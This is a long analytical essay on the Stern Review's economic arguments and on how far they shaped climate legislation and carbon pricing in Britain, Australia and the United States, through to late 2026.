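The Treasury also called climate policy "pro-growth" in 2006, but much of the gain then lay in avoiding later damage. Stern now expects much of the gain to come from the investment itself, through cheaper power, cleaner air and new industries. Benefits this early count for a lot at any ordinary discount rate, so most of the dispute with Nordhaus doesn't affect the argument.

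Stern argues that governments need to push for low-carbon investment even if it pays well, because emissions are only one of several market failures. Investors underfund research because competitors copy the results, lenders handle unfamiliar risks badly, and no single firm can redesign a power grid or a city's transport. These are good reasons for public action, but they don't prove that climate investment raises growth more than the same money would elsewhere. The British estimate for net zero is still a small net cost. The growth claim can at least be checked within a decade or two, unlike a predicted loss in 2200.

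### The trade-off inside a limit

A government that sets a limit on risk still has to weigh cost against damage. In the worked case, going from 550 to 500 ppm costs 1 per cent of consumption and lowers the chance of passing 5°C by 4 points, which is worthwhile only if passing 5°C is at least as bad as losing 25 per cent of consumption. Going on to 450 ppm would cost another 2 per cent and lower the chance by 2 more points. Stopping at 500 therefore makes sense only if passing 5°C is no worse than losing all consumption. By limiting the chance of passing 5°C to 5 per cent, the government has implicitly valued the damage at between 25 and 100 per cent of consumption.

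Stern and colleagues expect governments to consider costs when choosing the limit. As a first approximation, they suggest adding the limit to a standard model as a constraint. They concede that the model then cannot be used to choose the limit, only to find the best way to stay within it. By their account, the IPCC reported in 2018 that 2°C was much more dangerous than 1.5°C, and governments adopted the stricter aim partly because clean technology had become cheaper. A planner minimising total cost would also have moved towards a stricter target, for the same reasons.

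Their best reply is that people can agree on a limit without agreeing on the reasons for it. Everyone who puts the damage between 25 and 100 per cent would choose 500 ppm, although the range would be narrower if the table had smaller steps. More than 190 countries accepted the Paris limits without settling the discount rate or the value of an ice sheet. But the plans that governments submitted at Paris implied warming of 3°C or more, so their signatures are poor evidence of how much they would pay for safety.

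A strict limit also gives little guidance once warming exceeds it. Stern now says that warming is certain to pass 1.5°C, and a rule that excludes every path above 1.5°C gives no way to choose between 1.7 and 2.3°C. He recommends staying well below 2°C and perhaps returning to 1.5°C later. That advice is sensible, but it rests on the judgement that each extra fraction of a degree does more harm, and damage estimates are meant to make such judgements explicit.

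### Testing advice without a total

Critics could attack the Review because it published a number and the assumptions behind it. Dasgupta worked out the saving rate that Stern's values implied, and Tol and Yohe recalculated the damage with different values. It is harder to find evidence that a guardrail is in the wrong place, because "unacceptable risk" and "moderate cost" have no fixed size and a defender can usually reinterpret them.

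Stern and colleagues reply that the models' precision was never real. A modest change in the damage assumptions can raise the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide many times over, so a modeller can justify almost any target. They compare climate limits to the blood-alcohol limit for drivers, which works without anyone calculating the ideal amount to drink. However, legislators can check an alcohol limit against data from thousands of crashes, and no comparable record exists for 3°C of warming.

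The guardrail still depends on uncertain probabilities. Stern and colleagues say that science has no basis for estimating the odds of particular outcomes at 3.5°C, yet a government has to judge those odds to call a risk unacceptable. It needs only a rough judgement, which is an advantage over having to specify every outcome. Officials could make the advice easier to test by publishing the probabilities, deaths and costs they expect at each level of warming, along with the findings that would lead them to loosen the limit. They could still report different harms separately, as Stern prefers, and publish a money total beside them.

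### A fixed conclusion

The least charitable reading is that Stern kept his conclusion and changed his method whenever critics undermined it. *The Economics of Immense Risk* gives this reading some support. It starts from the gap between the Paris targets and the standard models' results, and concludes that the models, rather than the targets, are wrong. It also calls models more reasonable when their results are closer to the Paris targets, while maintaining that all such models are too sensitive to guide policy.

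The timing supports Stern. He was already calling the modelling secondary in the Review's annex and the 2008 lecture, long before he wrote about guardrails. He did not abandon models either. The version of DICE that he and Dietz altered kept warming to between 1.5 and 2°C. (Its carbon prices are per tonne of carbon dioxide, though IEMA's report of the work says carbon.)

Better evidence comes from researchers outside Stern's team. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated DICE with newer climate science, higher damage estimates and the range of discounting values that economists recommended in Drupp's survey. In the updated model, the policy that maximised welfare was in line with the Paris targets. In 2018 Nordhaus had used his own settings and found that the best path passed 3°C by 2100. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support Stern's conclusion, but only with assumptions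 that Nordhaus did not share.

Neither Stern's ethics nor his call for early action has changed much. He and his colleagues still describe discounting welfare only because it is in the future as discrimination by date of birth. Stern (2026), in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, says that the finding that action costs far less than inaction is "even stronger now". He doesn't need a percentage to say this as long as the gap between the two costs is obviously wide, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without an exact valuation of the house. The gap is probably wide enough for replacing coal power with solar. It may not be for the last and most expensive emissions cuts on the way to net zero, so a government would still need some estimate of the damage those cuts prevent.

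## How far the Review changed policy in Britain

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 was the first national law to set binding long-term limits on emissions. Environmental campaigners and the opposition parties had already made such a law politically achievable by the time the Review appeared, though writers often trace the Act to the Review. The Review probably mattered more in the following years, when it helped ministers, officials and business leaders to defend large emissions cuts as sound economics.

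### From the launch to the Act

Tony Blair and Gordon Brown launched the Review on 30 October 2006. Blair called it the most important report on the future that his government had published. Brown proposed that the European Union cut its emissions by 30 per cent by 2020 and at least 60 per cent by 2050. On 15 November the government used the Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, to promise a climate change bill.

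David Miliband, the environment secretary, published a draft bill in March 2007. The bill would require Britain to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 60 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050 and to stay within five-year limits called carbon budgets. A new Committee on Climate Change would advise on the limits. Brown became Prime Minister that June and later asked the committee to consider whether 60 per cent was enough.

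In October 2008 the committee recommended a cut of at least 80 per cent, covering all greenhouse gases. Ed Miliband, David's brother and the head of a new energy and climate department, accepted the advice within days. Later that month 465 MPs voted for the bill and only five Conservatives voted against it, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The bill became law on 26 November.

Neither target came from the Review. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, had proposed the 60 per cent cut in 2000, and the government had adopted it as a goal in 2003. For the 80 per cent cut, the committee first decided how much danger was acceptable: expected warming should stay close to 2°C, and the chance of 4°C should be very small. That meant roughly halving global emissions by 2050. The committee then assumed that emissions per person in Britain should be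 no higher than the world average by that date. This reasoning doesn't require an estimate of the damage in money. Stern had written of rich countries cutting their emissions by 60 to 80 per cent, a range that includes both targets.

### The campaign and the Conservatives

The idea for the bill predated the Review by more than a year. Early in 2005 Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, campaigners at Friends of the Earth, drafted a law with binding emissions targets, and backbenchers from the three main parties introduced it in Parliament that July. Friends of the Earth built a national campaign, the "Big Ask", around it. By the end of September 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion supporting such a law.

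Ministers still considered a law unnecessary. But David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to improve his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he endorsed the Big Ask and published his own draft bill. David Miliband said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea".

The most detailed study of these events, Carter and Jacobs's 2014 article *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, draws on interviews with ministers, advisers, officials and campaigners. All the interviewees described the "Cameron effect" as critical. Carter and Jacobs also name Friends of the Earth as the main promoter of the policy in 2005 and 2006. Jacobs had been Brown's adviser on climate and energy, so he had reason to emphasise a report that Brown commissioned. Yet he and Carter give much of the credit to a pressure group and an opposition leader,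 which makes their account more convincing.

The sources disagree about when the government changed its mind. Carter and Jacobs write that Miliband announced the bill within six weeks of Cameron's endorsement, which would be mid-October. Carbon Brief reports that Blair still would not commit himself when Cameron pressed him in the Commons on 25 October. On either account, the government decided before the Review was published or within about two weeks afterwards. Stern reported to Blair and Brown, so they may have known his conclusions before the public did, and his report may have made it easier for them to agree. But most MPs had already asked for a bill.

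The IPCC's 2007 report came too late to influence that decision, though it strengthened the case for a stricter target. Carter and Jacobs cite its finding that global emissions would have to peak by 2015 to keep warming to about 2°C. In March 2007, European leaders also agreed new targets that required Britain to cut its emissions by 34 per cent by 2020 and get 15 per cent of its energy from renewable sources.

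The main features of the Act had these origins:

| Feature | Origin |
|---|---|
| Emissions targets in law | Friends of the Earth's draft bill, 2005 |
| Five-year carbon budgets | The same draft, by Worthington's account; Cameron wanted annual targets |
| Independent committee | Cameron wanted one with executive powers; Labour made it advisory |
| 60 per cent target in the draft bill | Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, 2000 |
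| 80 per cent target in the Act | Committee on Climate Change, 2008 |

### The Treasury's role

Brown seems to have wanted public pressure for stronger climate policy. In December 2005, while Stern was working on the Review, Brown invited the heads of environmental groups to 11 Downing Street. He encouraged them to organise a mass campaign, which would help the government to justify doing more.

The Treasury was less enthusiastic than Brown. Carter and Jacobs write that the Treasury and the trade department held a "policy monopoly" before 2006 and wanted to rely mainly on Europe's carbon market to cut emissions. In the spring of 2006 ministers had to decide how far to tighten Britain's share of that market, with options ranging from 4.1 to 8 million tonnes of carbon below business as usual. Both departments wanted a figure near the bottom of the range, but Miliband persuaded Brown to accept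 the full 8 million, months before the Review appeared.

Brown also had doubts about binding targets. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Carbon Brief that Miliband could convince "a sceptical Gordon Brown" only because Cameron was so keen on the campaign. If she is right, Brown had commissioned the Review but needed a rival party's support before he would accept the law now associated with it. His first budget statement after the Review, in December 2006, doubled the tax on air passengers but raised fuel duty only in line with inflation.

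Much of the later change came from reducing the Treasury's control. In September 2006 Miliband set up an Office of Climate Change with staff from several departments and asked it to prepare the bill. The new energy department and the independent committee then gave supporters of stronger action their own base inside government. The Treasury had misgivings about the first carbon budgets, but ministers adopted them in 2009. A decade later the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that reaching net zero would cost more than £1 trillion, but the government legislated for it.

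The Treasury's sponsorship therefore did little to persuade the Treasury itself. It may have had more effect on companies and other departments, which could hardly dismiss a Treasury report as environmental campaigning.

### Which arguments persuaded people

The best evidence that the Review influenced policy concerns its simple comparison of costs. Carter and Jacobs found that before the Review, politicians treated climate change almost entirely as an environmental issue. Afterwards, both main parties talked about building a "low carbon economy". Business groups, including one that represented the big energy companies, adopted the phrase and often quoted Stern. In 2007 the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation, published a report supporting stronger targets. A senior civil servant told Carter and Jacobs that the Review was "really very important in building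 the economic case" for acting immediately.

This is good evidence that people used Stern's argument, but weaker evidence that it changed their minds, because people who already wanted action had good reason to quote a favourable number. Gillard (2016) calls the economic case "pivotal", but cites Carter and Jacobs for the claim, so the paper isn't independent support.

Stern's comparison was mostly about avoiding distant damage, but politicians increasingly justified early action by its benefits for jobs and growth, especially after the financial crash of 2008. In July 2009 the government announced £405 million for low-carbon industries, partly to help the economy out of recession.

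It is harder to tell how much Stern's standing as an economist mattered, because he also had the Treasury's backing and a memorable pair of numbers. William Cline had argued for stronger action in 1992, but British policy did not change comparably. That suggests an economist's authority was not enough, though Cline also lacked a mass campaign and an eager opposition leader. Business opinion had begun to shift before Stern published. In July 2006 a group of company leaders, encouraged by Blair, wrote to him asking for tough targets.

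The public heard warnings of catastrophe from several sources at around the same time. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* was released in Britain in September 2006, and in one survey 47 per cent of British respondents said it had changed their mind about climate change. Newspaper coverage had been rising since mid-2005 and jumped after the Review, but nobody can say how much of the public concern came from Stern. The danger of extreme warming clearly influenced the 80 per cent target, but the committee relied on climate science for this rather than on the small catastrophe component in PAGE2002.

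Of the Review's arguments, the case for a low discount rate has the least evidence of having persuaded anyone. Parliament heard objections to it during a Commons Treasury Committee inquiry into what the Review meant for Treasury policy, which reported in February 2008. One witness was the former Chancellor Nigel Lawson, whose evidence appears in Webb (2008), in *The Stern Review and the discount rate*. Like Nordhaus, Lawson objected to asking people to make sacrifices for much richer descendants. He called this part of the Review "not only highly contestable but highly contested".

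Webb's paper was a briefing for MPs, dated 9 June 2008, the day of the Commons' first full debate on the bill. MPs could read a clear account of the dispute before they voted. They backed the bill by an overwhelming majority, which suggests that few thought the dispute a reason to reject it. Some may have agreed with Stern's ethics, some may have thought the case strong at any reasonable discount rate, and some may not have read the paper.

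Stern's argument seems to have had a small effect on official practice. In July 2008 the Treasury told officials assessing very long-term projects to repeat their calculations with δ set to zero, which lowered the starting discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. The standard rate remained 3.5 per cent for another 18 years.

### The carbon price as a test

If the Review's damage estimate had guided policy, it should have affected the price officials put on carbon when they judged a new road or a building regulation. A higher price favours projects that reduce emissions over those that increase them.

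Britain had an official estimate of the damage from carbon emissions before the Stern Review. In 2002 the government recommended a figure of £70 per tonne of carbon, within a range of £35 to £140, rising by £1 a year. Critics questioned the figure, and the government commissioned two reviews in 2004. *The social cost of carbon* (Watkiss and Downing, 2008) summarises the results.

Watkiss and Downing found that published damage estimates differed by a factor of at least a thousand. In FUND, one of the leading models, raising δ from zero to 1 per cent cut the estimated damage from a tonne by about four-fifths, and with δ at 3 per cent, warming could even appear beneficial. Giving more weight to losses in poor countries could multiply the estimate by 5 to 15 when δ was zero. Most of the studies left out extreme weather, and almost none included major catastrophes or social upheaval. Watkiss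 and Downing considered £35 a reasonable lower limit, but concluded that nobody could give a central value with confidence.

They recommended that governments first choose a long-term goal and then a carbon price consistent with it, the order Stern also came to favour.

In December 2007 the environment department instead adopted a price based on the Review's damage estimates. It used the estimate of $30 a tonne of carbon dioxide for a path to 550 ppm, rather than the $85 estimate for business as usual. It therefore assumed that the world would act on Stern's advice. After adjusting for inflation and the growth of damage over time, the department set the price at £25.50 for 2007, rising by 2 per cent a year. Starting from $85 would have given a price of about £72.

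Switching from the old carbon price to the Review's would have made little difference to officials' verdicts on most projects, because the two prices were almost the same. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the old price of £70 per tonne of carbon was equivalent to £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The Review's price of $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide was also worth about £19 in the same year's money.

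In July 2009 the new energy department stopped basing the carbon price on damage estimates and based it instead on the cost of the most expensive emissions cut Britain would need to meet its targets. The table compares the two approaches for emissions that Europe's carbon market did not cover, such as those from cars and home heating. The prices are in pounds per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, in 2007 money for the first approach and 2009 money for the second.

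| Year of emission | Based on damage (2007) | Based on targets (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 60 |
| 2030 | 40 | 70 |
| 2050 | 60 | 200 |

Suppose a plan to insulate homes would save carbon in 2020 at a cost of £50 a tonne. The plan fails at the first carbon price and passes at the second. Once Parliament had set a limit on emissions, rejecting the plan based on the first price would have made little sense, because Britain would have had to make the same cut somewhere else, possibly at a higher cost.

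The 2009 price for 2020 was only £25 for power stations and factories inside the European market. The £25 and £60 prices each reflected the cost of staying within a different limit. They could not both measure the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same whether it comes from a power station or a car.

The target-based price for 2050 is more than three times the damage-based one. If Parliament had set its target by balancing costs against the Review's estimated damage, the two columns of the table should roughly match. The gap doesn't show that the damage estimate was too low, because Britain may have chosen to do more than its share, and the committee wanted a lower risk of extreme warming than a 550 ppm path allows. But when the target and the damage estimate implied different prices, the government kept the target. The Review's damage figures helped to justify action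 but had little influence on how far Britain decided to go.

The gap later widened. In 2021, after the target became net zero, officials set that year's central carbon price at £245 a tonne. The 2007 formula would have given less than £50, even after adjusting for inflation.

### Net zero and the pledge to repeal the Act

Agreement between the parties began to weaken soon after the Act passed. Carter (2014), in *The politics of climate change in the UK*, describes how criticism from the political right made climate change a more partisan issue and weakened Cameron's commitment as Prime Minister. The Act survived, and in 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero.

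On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, in opposition under Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) says the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive industry out of Britain. The party would replace the Act with a strategy that puts cheap energy first. May called the plan a "retrograde step". Reform UK, a party further to the right that was then leading in the polls, had already promised to abandon net zero.

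Carbon Brief replies that the Act sets targets but does not tell ministers how to meet them. That is correct, and the committee can only advise. But ministers cannot lawfully choose a set of policies that falls well short of the targets. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that Conservative ministers' plans for meeting them were unlawful.

Badenoch also argues that Britain, which produces about 1 per cent of global emissions, cannot tackle climate change alone. This limits how far Stern's comparison applies to one country. Suppose warming would cost every country 5 per cent of its income, and each could do its part to prevent this by spending 1 per cent. A country with 1 per cent of emissions that acted alone would prevent only about a hundredth of the damage. It would spend 1 per cent of its income to gain roughly 0.05 per cent, or 0.2 per cent if warming cost 20 per cent.

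The comparison therefore supports strong British action only if other countries also act, or if Britain's example helps to persuade them. Carbon Brief reports that 69 countries now have broad climate laws, up from four in 2008, and that New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based theirs on the British model. This is evidence that the Act influenced legislation abroad, but it does not prove that the Act reduced emissions there. Small emitters also matter, since countries that each produce 1 per cent or less of global emissions together produce about a third of the total.

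Official bodies still compare the cost of action with the cost of inaction. In July 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, estimated that 3°C of warming could reduce the size of the British economy by 8 per cent by the early 2070s. It found that failing to limit warming would cost the government far more than reaching net zero. But British spending alone cannot prevent 3°C of warming, so this comparison has the same limit as Stern's.

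Ministers now give more attention to energy security. On 2 June 2026 Ed Miliband, again energy secretary, proposed a carbon budget for 2038 to 2042 that would cut emissions to about 87 per cent below their 1990 level. He began his case for it with the crisis in the Middle East and its effect on energy markets (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The House of Lords approved the budget on 23 June but voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret that blamed the plan for higher energy prices and lower growth (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it.

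Two Conservative MPs have tried to start the process of repealing the Act. Christopher Chope, a backbencher, introduced a repeal bill in the 2026–27 session, and Andrew Bowie, an opposition frontbencher, put down a motion for another on 2 September 2026. Bowie's own website had said he was proud of the "landmark" Act, and a Labour MP read that passage to him in the Commons in November 2025. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, and Labour still has a large majority. The Conservatives continue to attack the targets. Their shadow chancellor, Andrew Griffith, who was once the government's Net Zero Business Champion, called them harmful in October 2026 (Holder, 2026, *Shadow Chancellor vows to axe red tape and taxes*).

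The Act was still in force in early December 2026. Its opponents will have their best chance to repeal it after the next general election, which must take place by August 2029.

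## What Australia and the United States did with the argument

Supporters of climate laws in Australia and the United States had much the same economic case as supporters in Britain. Yet Australia's parliament repealed the country's carbon price after two years, and the US Senate never passed one.

### The Garnaut Review

In April 2007 Kevin Rudd, then leader of Australia's Labor opposition, joined the state and territory governments in asking the economist Ross Garnaut to study climate policy. Garnaut (2008) described the study as a follow-on from Stern's "landmark review" with an Australian perspective. Rudd became Prime Minister later that year, and the national government joined in commissioning the study. Garnaut (2009) writes in *Climate Change and the Australian Agricultural and Resource Industries* that he delivered his final report in September 2008, on the morning of the largest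 one-day points fall in the history of the New York Stock Exchange.

Garnaut asked whether the benefits of cutting emissions would exceed the costs for Australia, rather than for the world as a whole, as Stern had. This is harder to answer because the result depends on what other countries do. He therefore compared a world that did nothing with two global agreements, one aiming for 550 ppm CO2e and one for 450 ppm, in which Australia did its fair share. That share would be an emissions cut of 80 per cent by 2050 under the 550 ppm agreement and 90 per cent under the 450 ppm agreement. Howes and colleagues point out that Garnaut's 450 ppm path first rises slightly above 500 ppm, which makes it roughly similar to Stern's 550 ppm path.

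Garnaut divided the costs of climate change into four types:

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Market losses that models can estimate | Lower farm output | Modelled to 2100 |
| 2. Market losses with too little data to model properly | Extra maintenance of infrastructure | Rough estimates to 2100 |
| 3. The risk of outcomes much worse than the median | Melting of the Greenland ice sheet | Judgement, with no money value |
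| 4. Losses outside markets | Damage to the Great Barrier Reef | Judgement, with no money value |

Stern's team had put versions of all these into one percentage. By keeping them apart, Garnaut avoided having to defend a price for catastrophe.

Garnaut also tried to avoid a dispute over discounting. He set δ at 0.05 per cent, even lower than Stern's, but used two values for η, 1 and 2. With income per person growing at 1.3 per cent a year, these give discount rates of 1.35 and 2.65 per cent. In his Cunningham Lecture (Garnaut 2010), he called an η of 2 "radically egalitarian" but said he had included it because other economists took it seriously. Australian government bonds returned about 2.2 per cent after inflation, so his range included a market rate for those who preferred one.

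Returns on shares are much higher, but Garnaut rejected them as the discount rate because they reward risks unrelated to the question. In *The Garnaut Review 2011*, Garnaut (2011) recalls telling a committee of politicians that a share-market rate would favour a policy with large benefits now that made humanity extinct in fifty years. Julia Gillard, by then Prime Minister, laughed and said the committee was unanimously against extinction. Such a rate does give little weight to the distant future. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 7 per cent, everything more than fifty years away makes up only about 8 per cent of the total value.

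### What the numbers left to judgement

Garnaut's modelling gave the net cost of each target, which is the cost of cutting emissions minus the type 1 and type 2 damage avoided by 2100. The figures are percentages of Australia's national income over the century:

| Target | Discounted at 1.35% | Discounted at 2.65% |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ppm | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 450 ppm | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Howes and colleagues observe that, on these numbers alone, doing nothing would rank above a 550 ppm target, and 550 above 450. Garnaut used his judgement to reverse this ranking. He expected warming of more than 5°C this century if nobody acted, and thought the effects on civilisation would probably be catastrophic. He thought the stricter target was worth its extra cost of less than 1 per cent of income because it lowered the chance of starting large-scale melting in Greenland from 26 to 10 per cent and improved the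 Great Barrier Reef's chances.

The discount rate hardly affects the table because the modelling stops in 2100, before most of the benefits arrive. Garnaut said the gains would make up the deficit within "a relatively short time" afterwards. Suppose that from 2100 the cuts raised national income by a steady 7 per cent, roughly all the damage he could measure at that date. The 550 ppm policy would then break even after about 25 years at his lower rate and about 60 at his higher one. At 5.5 per cent, the rate Nordhaus used in 2008 for the decades to 2050, it would never break even on market benefits alone. Garnaut had narrowed the argument about discounting, but his conclusion still depended on the rate. He accepted that a rate well above his range would make the case for strong cuts "much less clear-cut".

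It also depended on his emissions forecast. He expected the boom in China and other developing countries to continue, which put his projection close to the most extreme of the IPCC's scenarios. The warming this implied for this century is now very unlikely, so the case for deep cuts has to rest more on the danger at 3°C, where catastrophe is possible but not expected.

### The Productivity Commission staff's assessment

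Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had already examined Stern's methods. Rick Baker and three colleagues on its staff wrote an internal memorandum after the Review appeared. The commission released it in January 2008, while Garnaut was at work, as *The Stern Review: An Assessment of Its Methodology*. Baker and his colleagues credited Stern's team with important advances, above all in counting unlikely catastrophes and a wider range of damage. But they found that the team's value judgements had led to much higher estimates of damage, and lower estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, than in most earlier studies. They wanted more tests of other assumptions, so that ministers could see how much each one mattered.

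According to Energy News Bulletin's *Stern questions being asked*, the paper also said it was fair to criticise Stern for basing his results on a single high-emissions scenario. Garnaut used more than one discount rate, as requested, but his emissions projection was even higher than Stern's.

In *Reviewing the Stern Review*, Quiggin (2008) praised the staff paper as balanced. He thought economists had changed their minds so quickly that opponents of action, who were still attacking the science, were "flatfooted". His account of the profession was reasonable, but those opponents defeated the government's bill twice the following year.

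Garnaut's later replies to his critics focused on discounting and uncertainty. Some Australian economists had argued that uncertainty about the climate justified doing less. Garnaut answered that a wider spread of outcomes around the same average makes insurance more valuable. On discounting, he cited Arrow's break-even rate, which was too generous.

Garnaut also regretted that, despite his warnings, people had taken the quantified costs and benefits more seriously than the rest. He wondered whether "crude quantitative estimates" of the insurance value would have given it more weight. The Australian Treasury's modelling for the next attempt had the same imbalance. Its *Framework for analysis* explains that the figures cover only the costs of taking action, and that readers need to set them against separate work on the benefits. Garnaut had avoided much of the argument that Stern's single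 total provoked, but he had no such number to compare with the cost.

### A carbon price for two years

Both main parties went into the 2007 election promising emissions trading, in which the government limits total emissions and firms buy and sell permits. Rudd's bill failed in the Senate in August 2009. His government then negotiated a deal with the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, but Turnbull's party voted 42 to 41 to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The next day, 2 December, the Senate rejected the bill again, 41 to 33. Two of Turnbull's colleagues voted for it, while all five Greens voted against because they thought it too weak. With the Greens' support, it would have passed 38 to 36.

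The Copenhagen climate summit ended that month without a binding treaty. In April 2010 Rudd shelved the scheme until 2013 at the earliest, and in June his party replaced him with Gillard. Before the August election she promised, "There will be no carbon tax under the government I lead." She then lost her majority and needed support from the Greens and independents to govern. They set up the committee that Garnaut advised, and the government asked him to update his report.

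In May 2011 Garnaut recommended a fixed carbon price for three years, followed by emissions trading. He estimated that A$26 a tonne would raise about A$11.5 billion in its first year, and wanted most of the money to go to households. Parliament passed a similar plan in November, and the price began at A$23 on 1 July 2012. The Treasury expected it to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government offered an average of A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and benefits.

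Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", won the September 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University estimated that the carbon price had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes in two years.

Abbott replaced the carbon price with a A$2.55 billion fund that paid firms and farmers to reduce emissions. From 2016 a "safeguard mechanism" also limited emissions from large industrial sites, though the limits were loose. A new Labor government tightened them in 2023, and most now fall by 4.9 per cent a year until 2030. A site that exceeds its limit has to buy credits. Australian industry therefore faces a carbon price again, though it does not appear on household electricity bills.

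### Why the Australian price did not last

In his 2010 lecture Garnaut blamed vested interests, arguing that business pressure had overcome a public that still strongly supported large emissions cuts, though he added that a clearer public view would have been harder to resist. The coal industry did have a lot to lose, but polls suggest that public support was weakening too. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, regularly asks Australians whether the country should act on global warming now even at significant cost. The share who said yes fell from 68 per cent in 2006 to 46 per cent in 2010 and 36 per cent in 2012.

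Those years included the financial crisis, the end of a long drought and the failure of the Copenhagen climate talks, which did particular damage to the economic argument. Garnaut had acknowledged in 2009 that Australia would gain a negligible climate benefit from acting alone, and had written that any such action should be temporary and aimed at securing a global agreement. This left the government with little to say when no agreement was reached.

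Gillard's broken promise made matters worse. Her government had also added a new item to households' electricity bills but paid the compensation through tax returns and benefit payments, where fewer people noticed it. Estimates of damage in 2100 could do little to counter these problems or the campaign to label the policy a carbon tax. Peta Credlin, Abbott's former chief of staff, said in 2017 that it had not really been one, and described the campaign as "brutal retail politics".

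### The United States, 2006 to 2010

Garnaut told an audience in Washington that cutting emissions was as difficult in the United States as in Australia, because cheap fossil fuels had encouraged very high emissions per person in both. In 1997, long before Stern published, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions targets, for much the same reasons.

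The Bush administration received the Review politely but did not change its policy. A White House spokeswoman called it another contribution to an already abundant economic literature. Stern testified to a Senate committee in February 2007, but Bush still preferred research, voluntary programmes and fuel standards to a limit on emissions.

The best chance of a national law came under Barack Obama. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up emissions trading, also called cap and trade, by 219 votes to 212. It would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against it, many of them from districts that depended on coal, heavy industry or farming. In the Senate, opponents could block most bills unless 60 of the 100 members voted to proceed. The Democratic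 leaders there gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

The debate was mostly about household costs. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put this bill's net cost at about $175 per household in 2020, while Republican leaders claimed more than $3,000. Neither the budget office nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a value on the damage the bill would avoid, so Congress, like Australia's parliament, had official figures for only the cost side of Stern's comparison.

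The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in a 2013 study that the bill's supporters had bargained with large companies and neglected to build a popular movement. If she is right, they lacked the popular backing that Friends of the Earth had given British MPs before the Review appeared.

### The American social cost of carbon

The economics had a more direct effect inside federal agencies, which must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. In November 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that officials could not set fuel standards without counting the value of cutting carbon emissions, which was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then set up an interagency group to choose one figure for all federal agencies.

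The group's 2010 report averaged the results of three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE2002. It put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2010 at $5 with a discount rate of 5 per cent, $21 at 3 per cent and $35 at 2.5 per cent, and used $21 as its central value. The group included the 2.5 per cent rate partly in response to ethical objections to rates of 3 per cent or more, so Stern's side of the debate affected the range but not the central value.

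Later administrations changed the number repeatedly. The first row of this table refers to emissions in 2010, and the next three to emissions in 2020:

| Year of decision | Damage counted | Main discount rate | Value per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $21 |
| 2017, Trump | United States only | 3% and 7% | about $7 and $1 |
| 2021, Biden | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
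| 2023, Biden's EPA | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| 2025, Trump | None, unless a law requires it | 3% and 7% in those cases | None in most decisions |

Discounting explains much of this, but not all. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the difference between $51 and $7 comes mostly from ignoring harm outside the United States. Raising the rate to 7 per cent then reduces the value by another factor of about seven.

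The increase under Biden can be split in a similar way. At a 2.5 per cent discount rate, the 2021 method gave $76 and the 2023 method gave $120, so newer climate science and damage estimates raised the value by a little under 60 per cent. The reductions in the discount rate, from 3 to 2.5 and then to 2 per cent, account for the rest, which is about two-thirds of the increase in proportional terms. The split is approximate because the EPA's rates vary with economic growth and the older ones were fixed.

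A regulation that cuts emissions at $40 a tonne passes with Biden's values and fails with those of 2017, but in practice the choice of value has had less effect than this suggests. In a 2015 paper, Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal regulations since 2008 and found little evidence that including a carbon value had changed officials' choices. Many regulations already passed because of other benefits, such as fuel savings or cleaner air. The $190 figure could have had more effect, but it was in use for only about a year.

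On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. Under guidance issued that May, agencies were to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Most federal decisions in 2026 therefore give climate damage no money value, which is close to the position the court rejected in 2007.

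### The contrast with Britain

A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass its programme. Rudd and Obama both needed Senate votes they did not control, so a few senators could block their bills. This helps explain why those bills failed, but not why Australia's later law was repealed. Australia's parliament had created an independent Climate Change Authority, much like Britain's committee. Abbott tried to abolish it and the Senate refused, but the carbon price it was meant to oversee was gone within two years.

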